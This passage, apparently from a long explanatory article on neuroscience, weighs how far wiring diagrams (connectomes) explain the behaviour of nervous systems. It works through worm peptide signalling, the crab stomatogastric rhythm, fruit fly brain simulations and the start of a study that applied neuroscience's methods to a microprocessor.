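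The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has only a few weak synapses onto other neurons, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In the living worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses were smaller or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. A signal could in principle have reached them through synapses in two or three steps, but only through single contacts that anatomists had found in just one of four worms.

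The group then searched for other pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but reliably non-connected in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the functional connections they had identified. These connections appear to depend wholly on extrasynaptic signalling. The signals were about as fast as those of the other functional connections, although biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow modulators.

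The number 53 could be too low or too high. Two neurons that communicate through synapses and peptides in parallel would still respond in the mutants, so the search would miss them. The study's preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), noted that a signal might cross a synapse on part of its route and diffuse along the rest, and would then pass the test without being purely extrasynaptic. The test also assumes that the mutation disrupts only dense-core vesicles.

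A much larger estimate comes from genetics. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) made a draft map of the signals neuropeptides could carry. From laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, they kept 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then used data on gene activity to identify which neurons make each peptide and which have its receptor. They drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide that another can detect, if the two are close enough together.

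How far peptides travel was unknown, so the map of peptide signalling relies on inferring their range from where genes are active. One peptide gene, for example, is active only in neurons whose fibres run in one layer of the nerve ring, while its receptor occurs in all four layers, so the peptide presumably crosses between layers. The map has two versions. The stricter one connects only neurons with fibres in the same bundle and contains 34% of all possible connections. The other allows signals throughout a region such as the head and contains 44%, compared with 2.5% for the map of synapses.

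The stricter map has roughly 31,000 peptide connections, while about 2,300 pairs of neurons have a synaptic link. Only 1,522 pairs have both a chemical synapse and a peptide connection. The map also includes neurons that seem isolated in the synaptic diagram. The CAN pair, for example, has no chemical synapses but exchanges peptide signals with much of the nervous system. AVD, a type of interneuron, could signal to the oxygen-sensing neuron PQR through 18 combinations of peptide and receptor.

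These connections are only possible ones, since a neuron may make a peptide without releasing it at a given moment, and a receptor may change how excitable a cell is without making it respond at once. The counts of 31,000 inferred connections and 53 measured ones therefore conflict less than they seem to. A measured pair had to show a consistent response within 30 seconds and have no other effective route. The inferred map includes every pair with the necessary molecules, and nobody yet knows how many of those pairs use them to signal.

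### Changing states, modules and hubs

Even a complete list of synapses and peptides would be a static description, and some of the worm's neurons change roles. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brain together with a variety of behaviours. They then modelled how each neuron encodes behaviour, meaning how its activity consistently varies with what the worm does. When they mapped the results onto the connectome, they found that certain neurons change what they encode depending on the worm's state. A researcher therefore can't attach one permanent label to each neuron in the diagram. The recordings do not show which connections cause the change, because the group observed neurons and behaviour without intervening on either.

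A worm's state may also help explain why responses varied so much in Randi and colleagues' experiment. Stimulating the same neuron in genetically identical worms, or twice in the same worm, could produce responses that differed in size and sometimes in sign. They suggested several causes, including the network's recent history, modulating chemicals and differences in wiring between individuals. Andrew Leifer, who led the work, told The Transmitter that he would like to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger, and see how the pattern of signals changes.

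Even if the wiring doesn't predict neural activity in detail, its broad layout might still match that of the functional connections. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this idea by comparing the wiring among 188 head neurons with the functional connections in the Princeton data. They used the same algorithm to divide each network into modules, groups of neurons with similar patterns of connection.

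The algorithm divided the wiring into 20 modules and the signalling network into six. Neurons from one wiring module tended to be scattered over several signalling modules, so the six larger modules were mostly not unions of the 20 smaller ones. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the two divisions scored about 0.1. Forcing the algorithm to find the same number of modules in both networks brought the score closer to 0.

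The one clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, whose neurons formed a module in both networks. Only two synaptic connections link these neurons to the rest of the nervous system, so this module is about the most conspicuous feature of the wiring. The match was still partial, because signals passed between the pharynx and other modules far more than expected from the wiring.

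Dvali and colleagues also looked for hubs, neurons with many connections that are densely linked to one another. The two networks had mostly different hubs. Only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair involved in crawling backwards, were hubs in both. This result counts against researchers' frequent assumption that a neuron with many synapses must be influential.

*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes earlier imaging work in which the connectome's hub neurons were strongly associated with correlations in activity across the brain, and inhibiting several hubs at once disrupted those correlations. Both findings can be true, because a neuron might help to coordinate activity that is already under way yet produce few reliable responses when an experimenter stimulates it alone in a quiet, immobilised worm. Dvali suggested to The Transmitter that well-connected neurons may be active only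 in certain contexts or internal states.

### A model restricted to the worm's real connections

The best evidence in favour of the wiring came from the same laboratory and the same data. In late 2024, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow posted the preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. They built a linear model, like the two-neuron example, with random noise added. In this model, one neuron could directly influence another only if the connectome contains a synapse between them. They fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the recordings instead of trying to work them out from anatomy.

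They tested it on worms they had not used for the fitting. They stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the simulated responses of all the others with the measured ones. The model matched the measured responses 92% as well as one group of worms matched another. This doesn't mean it explained 92% of the activity, because responses differ between worms and even the average of one group predicts another imperfectly. If the match between two groups were 0.50 on some scale, the model would score 0.46. That would be close to the best score possible with such variable data, but much of the variation would remain unexplained.

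The model also reproduced responses in neurons that have no synapse with the stimulated neuron, by passing the signal along chains of neurons. When the researchers hid some neurons' activity from the model, it accurately predicted that activity from the other neurons.

A sufficiently flexible model can fit almost anything, so comparisons with other versions matter more than the score. Creamer and colleagues scrambled the connectome, keeping the number of connections but changing which neurons they join, and fitted the model again. It did much worse with just as many adjustable parameters, so the original's advantage must come from the worm's actual wiring. The Transmitter reports that a model with no restriction on its connections also performed poorly. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the model either.

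The two studies used the wiring differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the failure that Randi and colleagues reported. The 2023 simulation mainly tested whether anatomy could predict neural activity, and it had to derive the strength and sign of every connection from synapse counts and gene activity. The later model used the connectome only to determine which connections could exist, and took the rest from recorded activity.

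For example, a single recording can determine the signs and strengths of the synapses between neurons A and B. Suppose a researcher knows only that the two neurons synapse onto each other. She gives A an input of 1 and observes that A settles at 0.8 and B at −0.4. B's activity is −0.5 times A's, so A inhibits B with strength 0.5. A is 0.2 below its input, so B must contribute −0.2. Since B's activity is −0.4, B must excite A with strength 0.5.

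But this reasoning works only because she knows that nothing else is involved. If there could be a third neuron, C, then A might have settled at 0.8 because it excites C and C inhibits it, while B has no effect on A. The recording of A and B fits both explanations, but a wiring diagram in which C has no contact with either neuron rules out the second.

The worm's head allows far more such explanations. Its 188 neurons make 35,156 ordered pairs, and Dvali and colleagues count only 3,250 with even one synaptic contact. Using the connectome therefore rules out about nine in ten possible direct connections before the fitting starts. An unrestricted model has to infer these absences from the recordings, and 113 worms may not be enough. With much more data it might perform as well as the restricted model, in which case the connectome would be valuable partly as a substitute for experiments that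 nobody has done yet.

Randi and colleagues also fitted connection strengths and signs to the measured responses, and still got poor agreement. Their method may partly explain this. According to their preprint, they fitted the values as if the network were linear and had settled into a steady state, but tested them in a simulation without those simplifications, where the same values may not work as well. They also scored the result against perfect prediction, which is impossible because the responses vary, whereas Creamer and colleagues scored theirs against how well the responses repeat.

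Leifer interprets the later result as showing that "most signaling is happening along the wires". That may be right, but the model's success doesn't prove it, because a fitted connection can reproduce the effect of a signal that travels some other way. For example, the connectome allows a connection at the synapse between AFD and AIY, and a fit to recordings would presumably make it excitatory, since AFD excites AIY. But peptides seem to cause that excitation, so the model would wrongly attribute it to the synapse. Similarly, a chain of fitted connections could reproduce the effect of a signal that diffuses between two neurons with no synapse. Matthew Creamer, the preprint's lead researcher, told The Transmitter that extrasynaptic signalling could be very important for individual connections even if it accounts for little of the total, and that differences between animals may have led the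 team to underestimate it.

Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, thought the model might be a significant advance because it provides evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity. He added that researchers cannot tell from the model where that causality comes from. They can use it to predict fairly well how neuron B will respond when neuron A becomes active, but they don't learn which of the many routes between the two mattered. He suggested testing the model on a part of the nervous system that biologists understand relatively well, such as the sensory system.

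### Measuring every neuron

Recordings may be able to supply what the wiring leaves out, and *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting far more of them, across the whole worm. Its many authors include Konrad Kording, who also co-wrote the microprocessor study, and they take chip design as their model. Biologists have something like the worm's netlist, a list of which components connect to which, but they lack rules for how its neurons behave, equivalent to the rule for a transistor. The paper quotes Bargmann and Marder's remark that nobody could get from a wiring diagram to "the dynamics of even two neurons" without knowing the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of the cells.

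The proposal is to measure an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell. Each function gives a cell's activity over time from the worm's internal state and the activity of the cells that influence it by any means. Researchers would then connect the functions in a computer, add a simulated body and environment, and see whether the result behaves like a worm.

Researchers have to determine the functions through interventions, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. Earlier simulations ran into this problem. Haspel and colleagues think OpenWorm stalled for lack of experiments designed to produce data from interventions.

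One proposal for getting the data is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. A typical worm would have about two such neurons, and the combination would vary from worm to worm. A flash of light would then stimulate those neurons without a precisely aimed laser. Machines would move the worms through narrow channels and line up ten at a time under a microscope, and software would identify the neurons. One such setup could process an estimated 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons.

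A neuron's response to two inputs together may differ from the sum of its responses to each, so the paper proposes stimulating combinations of neurons. It argues that a year of experiments could sample the possible inputs densely. But while pairs are relatively easy to test, 302 neurons form about 4.5 million groups of three, and each combination may have different effects in different internal states. Researchers would therefore have to test a sample and use a model to predict the rest. The project would also have to find out how large that sample must be.

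One proposed test of success requires a single model to reproduce crawling, feeding, defecation, egg-laying and mating, and to respond to new stimuli and interventions as real worms do. Simulated worms should also vary from one another as much as real worms do. The test leaves out learning because learning takes longer than the experiments currently possible at this scale.

Researchers have the components of such a project but not yet the data. The closest data set so far is the Princeton atlas, which covers two-thirds of the neuron pairs in the head, mostly with one neuron stimulated at a time. Haspel and colleagues point out that work of this kind has revealed only average, linear effects of one neuron on another. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter that argues for much the same programme, describes the existing data sets as too small for a model of the whole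 worm. They also come from different animals, so nobody can match a worm's activity to its own wiring and molecules. The essay recommends recording a worm's neural activity first and then mapping the same animal's synapses and proteins under a microscope.

Haspel and colleagues count the ability to simulate a nervous system as one kind of understanding, but they describe a working simulation as only the first step. Researchers would use it to run experiments quickly and cheaply, such as removing a neuron or changing a connection, to find out which parts of the activity amount to something like a memory or a decision.

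## Have the wiring diagrams of crabs and fruit flies explained more?

The worm might be a bad test case. Its neurons were too small to record from when biologists mapped them, and many also signal with peptides that bypass the synapses. Crabs and lobsters have a much smaller circuit whose neurons are large enough for electrodes, so physiologists know which connections excite and which inhibit. The fruit fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, and since 2024 modellers have used its connectome to make predictions that have mostly been right.

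### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have known its wiring for decades. Its best-studied part, the pyloric circuit, squeezes and opens the rear of the stomach about once a second. It keeps up this rhythm even after researchers remove the ganglion and its neighbours from the animal.

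The rhythm starts with a neuron called AB, which tends to fire in bursts. Gap junctions couple it to two PD neurons, so all three burst together and inhibit two other neuron types, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, which delays PY. Then PY recovers and silences LP. The next burst from AB and PD inhibits both, and the cycle repeats.

LP and PY receive inhibition from the same source and inhibit each other, so someone reading the wiring diagram could guess that they take turns firing. The diagram doesn't show which fires first, because that depends on how fast each one recovers from inhibition. Recovery speed depends on the cell's ion channels and the speed of its synapses. If PY recovered faster than LP, the same graph could produce the order PD, PY, LP.

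Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, can alter these properties within one animal. According to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, some reach the ganglion as hormones in the blood, and others come from neurons in neighbouring ganglia whose fibres run into this one. A modulator that strengthens an inward current in AB makes AB burst more often, which speeds up the whole rhythm. One that weakens the synapse from PY to LP can let LP fire for longer. Under some modulators, certain neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to a slower one that moves the teeth inside the stomach.

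The neurons and synapses stay the same throughout. Even a researcher who knows the ganglion's wiring, including which synapses excite and which inhibit (information the worm's map lacks), still needs to know which chemicals are present to predict what the circuit will do.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a circuit's properties have to be set for it to produce a given rhythm. They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model cells, treating the AB and PD neurons as one, and simulated more than 20 million versions with different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different settings could produce virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

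A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose LP's delay after the AB burst equals the inhibition it received divided by its tendency to recover. One crab has an inhibition of 2 and a recovery tendency of 1, and another has 4 and 2. Both have a delay of 2, so their rhythms look the same. Now suppose a modulator adds 1 to each crab's tendency to recover. The first crab's delay falls to 2/2, or 1, and the second's to 4/3, or about 1.33, so the existing difference between the crabs now affects the delay.

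Real crabs behave similarly. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many properties that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold between measurements in the real ganglion. The crabs all coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but extreme changes disrupted their rhythms and exposed the differences between individuals. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances* reports that circuits heated to extreme temperatures "crash" in different ways.

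Later models have confirmed that a circuit's settings can vary widely while its behaviour stays similar. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of simulated circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* studied 100 models with different settings and similar rhythms, and found that changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own currents. A connectome records the synapses but omits these currents, so it leaves out the properties to which the rhythm was more sensitive.

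So one graph can serve several functions, depending on the animal's chemical state, and many different settings of that graph can produce the same function. Adjusting a simulation until it behaves correctly is therefore as risky for the crab as for the worm. A simulation with the first crab's settings would wrongly predict how a modulator or a hot day affects the second crab.

People can still understand the rhythm despite both facts. A pacemaker inhibits two followers, which recover in turn and inhibit each other, and this short account applies to all the settings. Physiologists worked it out over decades by recording neurons and disabling them, which also revealed the wiring. In the terms used for the pocket calculator, they can state the algorithm for a typical crab but can't predict in detail what an individual crab's circuit will do under stress.

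### The fly's brain as a simple simulation

In October 2024 the international FlyWire group published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of it into a simulation of 127,400 neurons.

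They gave every neuron the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Brief electrical pulses from other neurons, called spikes, push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires its own spike and its voltage resets.

The connectome determines the size of each push, which is proportional to the number of synapses from one neuron to the other. Each synapse contributes 0.275 millivolts, so if a neuron makes 20 synapses onto another, one spike gives the second neuron a drive of 5.5 millivolts. But the drive fades within milliseconds and the voltage responds more slowly, so the voltage rises by only about 0.9 millivolts. Reaching the threshold requires a rise of 7 millivolts, which would take nine such spikes arriving together.

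The direction of the push depends on the transmitter. Researchers had already trained software to predict from the electron micrographs which transmitter each synapse releases. If the software assigned more than half of a neuron's output synapses to GABA or glutamate, Shiu and colleagues treated the neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory.

They took the other numbers from earlier experiments and models, except for the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose that value so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The simulated fly's basic response to sugar is therefore partly built in. But when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths as a control, MN9 responded in only one of 100 simulations, so the choice of 0.275 millivolts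 alone can't explain the response.

They made predictions by activating chosen neurons in the simulation and recording which others fired, or by silencing neurons one at a time to see which ones a response depended on. They then compared the predictions with the results of earlier experiments and of new ones in which they used light to switch neurons on or off in living flies.

| Prediction from the simulation | Result in real flies |
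|---|---|
| Ten known types of feeding neuron respond to sugar | All ten do |
| Eight of these ten can activate MN9 on their own | All ten can make the fly extend its proboscis |
| Of 106 cell types in the feeding region, 11 activate MN9 and 95 do not | Ten of the 11 do, and so do four of the 95 |
| Silencing any of six neurons weakens the response to water | It does for five of them |
| Taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding, but not when the sugar is very strong | Correct on both counts |
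| Touch neurons called JO-F fail to activate aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming of the antennae | Correct |

The last two predictions are the most impressive. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons attract flies to weak salt, so their suppression of feeding was unexpected. Nobody could have made the grooming prediction from direct connections alone, because JO-F neurons make 78 synapses onto aBN1, while a second group of touch neurons that activates it strongly makes only 103. The simulation suggested that JO-F neurons do not activate aBN1 because they also excite three other neurons that inhibit it. Silencing those three in the simulation allowed JO-F to activate aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in flies.

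Overall, 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. This figure overstates the simulation's accuracy, because most of the 106 cell types don't move the proboscis. Guessing "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the simulation. A more informative result is that the simulation found ten of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls to 84% when this experiment is excluded, which is still high for a model with identical neurons and one adjustable number.

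Some of the success depends on knowledge that isn't in the wiring diagram. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, depending on the receptor, and Shiu and colleagues assumed from earlier work that it inhibits them. When they instead assumed that it excites them, the simulated bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

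The errors also have recognisable causes. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a resting neuron does nothing. In the fly, a neuron called Phantom probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the cells beyond it. The simulation can't reproduce this. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, and when they disrupted a gene that neurons need to process peptides, flies responded as though Usnea had been silent.

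The fly simulation looks much more successful than the similar worm simulation, but its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether one neuron can make another fire or whether silencing a neuron weakens a response, and they warn that the simulation's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Even the worm simulation retained some of this coarser information. Shiu and colleagues also chose short pathways from known sensory neurons to known motor or command neurons, and they expect their method to do badly where neuromodulators or extrasynaptic signals matter a lot.

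The fly's brain may also suit this treatment. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) analyses a mathematical model of the brain's activity and finds that the activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another, even though almost any two neurons have a short path between them, as in the worm. If real brains work like this, a simulation can get a feeding circuit right while being wrong about most of the rest. Testing whether they do will require experiments that disturb neurons in living flies.

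Shiu and colleagues' simulation makes useful predictions and led them to a plausible mechanism for grooming. But they don't have a brief explanation of how a fly decides whether to eat. To get one, they would have to study the simulation much as they study the fly, although the experiments would be far cheaper.

### Adding the problem to the wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) specified what the circuit is for, which the connectome does not show. They modelled 64 cell types in the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye, which detects motion among other things.

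The researchers pieced the fly's wiring together from partial maps and repeated the same local pattern in 721 columns across the visual field, which gave them 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They knew how many synapses each connection has, and they inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits. They didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strongly one synapse of each kind acts. They assumed that cells of the same type share these properties, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the connectome, they would have needed well over a million.

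They then trained the model like an artificial neural network. They played video clips to the simulated light-sensing cells, and a small second network, the decoder, used the activity of the model's other cells to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusted the 734 numbers and the decoder to reduce the error. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

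Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared them with 26 published studies of real flies. Biologists had established for 32 cell types whether they respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells that of dark ones, and that the cells sending signals to them have no preferred direction.

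In the trained models, a T4 cell receives quick excitation from one point in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. Suppose the inhibition takes 20 milliseconds longer than the excitation, and a bright edge takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the points. If the edge reaches the excitatory point first, the inhibition arrives 40 milliseconds after the excitation, too late to prevent a response. If it reaches the inhibitory point first, excitation and inhibition arrive together and cancel. The cell therefore responds to motion in only one direction.

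This is an algorithm in Marr's sense, but the researchers did not discover it in the wiring. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a similar scheme in 1965 for cells in the rabbit's retina, and experiments on flies had already found evidence of the mechanism in T4 cells. The researchers showed that training a model with the fly's real connections on the task can produce this mechanism, and the trained model indicated which cells do which part. It also unexpectedly suggested that a cell type called TmY3 may belong to a second motion pathway.

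The group also tested stripped-down versions of the model, which helps show what the wiring contributed. With the full connectome but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted well whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, but it failed to predict which direction of motion they prefer. The preference for light or dark depends mostly on which connections excite and which inhibit, whereas the preference for direction depends on timing, as the order of firing does in the crab. Training on the task without the detailed wiring also gave poor predictions, so the method needed both the wiring and the training. Because the study compared models with and without a connectome, it is better evidence for a connectome's value than the testimony of worm researchers.

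Even together, the wiring and the task did not determine how every cell responds. For one kind of T4 cell, which in real flies responds to upward motion, some models got the direction right, some had the cell respond to downward motion, and some gave it no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The error was less than half a percent higher in the backward models than in the correct ones, because the decoder can learn which direction the cell's response stands for, even if it is the wrong one for a real fly. The correct and backward models also differed in which of two other cells, Mi4 or Mi9, responds to brighter light. Recording from one of those cells in a living fly would therefore be enough to rule out the backward models.

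Sebastian Seung, who argued for mapping brains in the 2012 debate with Movshon, has tried to infer function from wiring without training or recordings. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined the pattern of inputs to six cell types in the fly's optic lobe and predicted that they detect the orientation of lines and edges, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. Movshon had doubted that anyone could infer function from a graph in this way. But Seung offered his conclusion as a prediction for physiologists to test, and he could recognise the pattern partly because neuroscientists had been studying orientation detectors in mammals since the 1950s.

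### How many neurons have to be recorded?

Since a recording can separate two groups of models, a more general strategy may be to get the wiring from a connectome and then record a few neurons to settle the remaining uncertainty. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out when this should succeed in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.

The researchers used pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network represented a real brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but started without knowing the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the tests used wiring from real flies, one from a larval circuit that controls movement and the other from an adult circuit that tracks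 which way the fly is facing.

Recording a small number of neurons was enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of values needed to describe the pattern across all the neurons at a given moment, and not on the size of the network. In a circuit that tracks direction, for example, the active neurons form a bump whose position represents the fly's heading. A researcher who knows where the bump is knows roughly what every neuron is doing, whether the circuit has 50 neurons or 5,000. Researchers would need to record more neurons in a network where many groups of neurons vary independently.

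Without the teacher's wiring, the student failed to infer the activity of unrecorded neurons. The later worm model fits this pattern, since it could predict the activity of hidden neurons when its builders restricted it to the worm's real connections.

This offers hope that researchers won't need to record every neuron in a brain, but the student and teacher follow the same kind of equations. A real fly may have peptides, gap junctions and changing internal states that the student cannot represent, so a student that fits a few recorded neurons could still be wrong about the others.

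Lappalainen and colleagues did a related experiment with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They treated each network's wiring as a connectome and retrained copies with that wiring on the same task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of the copies' neurons correlated with that of the originals at 0.85 (1 is a perfect match). At 80% the correlation fell to 0.38, because a dense network has many more ways of doing the task. Sparsity mattered much less when the copies also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, with the correlation staying above 0.9 at every density.

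### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that finds food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a body. The company is much more cautious in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 simulation, was part of the team.

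| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | The simulation by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The trained network by Lappalainen and colleagues, which has little influence on the behaviour so far |
| Signals from brain to body | A few output neurons with known roles, out of more than 1,000 |
| How strongly those neurons affect movement | Values the team chose by hand |
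| Walking | Controllers that earlier training had taught to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a fly |

When the virtual fly turns towards food, the simulated brain sends a signal to turn, and the trained controllers move the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the realistic walking comes from the controllers, so it is not evidence about the connectome. The connectome is used only to simulate the activity between the sensory neurons and the output neurons, and Shiu and colleagues had already simulated that part for feeding and grooming without a body. The company says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's whole repertoire of behaviour.

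Some of this caution disappeared as the news spread. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives the accuracy of the underlying brain model as 95%. Shiu and colleagues report 91%, and the 95% figure matches only the result of their test of 106 cell types.

Other researchers have used the connectome to control the legs as well. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes an artificial network with the fly's wiring that makes a simulated fly start walking, go straight and turn. Artificial networks with quite different wiring can also learn to control walking, so this result doesn't show that the fly's wiring was important. A fair test would compare the network with a scrambled version in which each neuron keeps the same number of connections, after training both in the same way from the same starting point.

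The result of such a comparison may depend on what researchers measure. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the number and strength of connections determine the overall response of a model of the larva's brain, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel through it. A scrambled network might therefore show normal overall activity but still send a taste signal to the wrong place.

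The virtual fly also lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon Systems would like to add. In June 2026 researchers published a map of the fly's entire nervous system and its connections to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes distributed local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything centrally. In the virtual fly, trained controllers and hand-chosen values replace many of those circuits.

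## What did neuroscience's methods find in a fully known microprocessor?

When researchers cannot explain how the nervous system of a worm, crab or fly works, they can usually point to missing data, such as the strengths of the synapses or the peptides in circulation. Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor, for which almost no data was missing. They had a record of every transistor, could read the voltage on every wire at every moment, and knew from textbooks how the chip computes. They could therefore check the results of neuroscience's standard methods against a known answer.

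Brains are unsuitable for such a test because of a circular problem that Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Researchers need very large recordings to find out whether their algorithms for analysing them will work, but they can't tell whether such recordings are worth collecting until the algorithms have been tested.

### Brown's computer

Neuroscientists had imagined this kind of experiment before. In Brown's parable, several teams study the same sort of computer, including the researchers who learn to diagnose broken disk controllers. An EEG researcher fits a cap of electrodes to the motherboard and finds that activity around the processor rises when there is a lot to compute. An imaging team films the heat each component gives off and reports that opening a file involves a network of processor, memory, controller and disk. They call the processor a hub because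 its activity correlates with that of many other parts.

A physiologist then lowers an electrode into the processor in ten-micron steps and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. He is recording a single bit in the arithmetic unit, but he concludes that he has found an area that represents numbers. Finally, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, selects the few with only display problems, and infers that the video card is necessary for video.

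Most of these findings are true, and some are useful for repairs, but nobody in the story can say how a computer works. Brown concluded that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms, comparable to circuit theory in engineering, and experiments that test specific mechanisms. Brown could choose the outcome of his parable, though, while Jonas and Kording had to run the analyses and accept the results.

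### The chip and the right answer

The microprocessor was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 team had already reconstructed the chip from physical specimens. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a light microscope in 72 tiles. Software and human annotators then traced the wires and components to produce a netlist of 3,510 switching transistors. Another 1,018 transistors only hold wires at a high voltage by default. These depended on a layer that the team could not photograph, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

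The team also reconstructed the Atari's graphics chip and wrote a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used a faster version to simulate ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, producing more than 250 frames of video per game. They treated the three games as the microprocessor's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the microprocessor only started each game and let it run.

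Jonas and Kording said in advance what a satisfying explanation would look like. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these signals connect two one-byte registers to the arithmetic unit. The unit adds the numbers, and the result goes to a register or back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which breaks down into one-bit adders, then gates and finally transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't involve individual transistors. They would judge an analysis by how far it led towards this hierarchy.

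### Sorting transistors by their connections

Jonas and Kording began with the netlist. In 2015 they had published a method for sorting neurons into types, based on the assumption that cells of the same type have similar patterns of connection that depend on distance. They applied this method to the part of the chip that contains three registers.

The method sorted the transistors into sensible types. One type contained clocked transistors, which hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two types consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. Another type controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires.

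These are real differences in function, which makes this one of the study's more informative results. But the chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so a researcher would be wrong to treat the groups as different kinds of component, as one might with cell types in a brain. The groups reflect where each transistor sits in the surrounding circuitry. They don't show how inverters and storage combine into a register, or what a register is for. Jonas and Kording could name the groups because they already knew what the circuits did.

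### The Donkey Kong transistors

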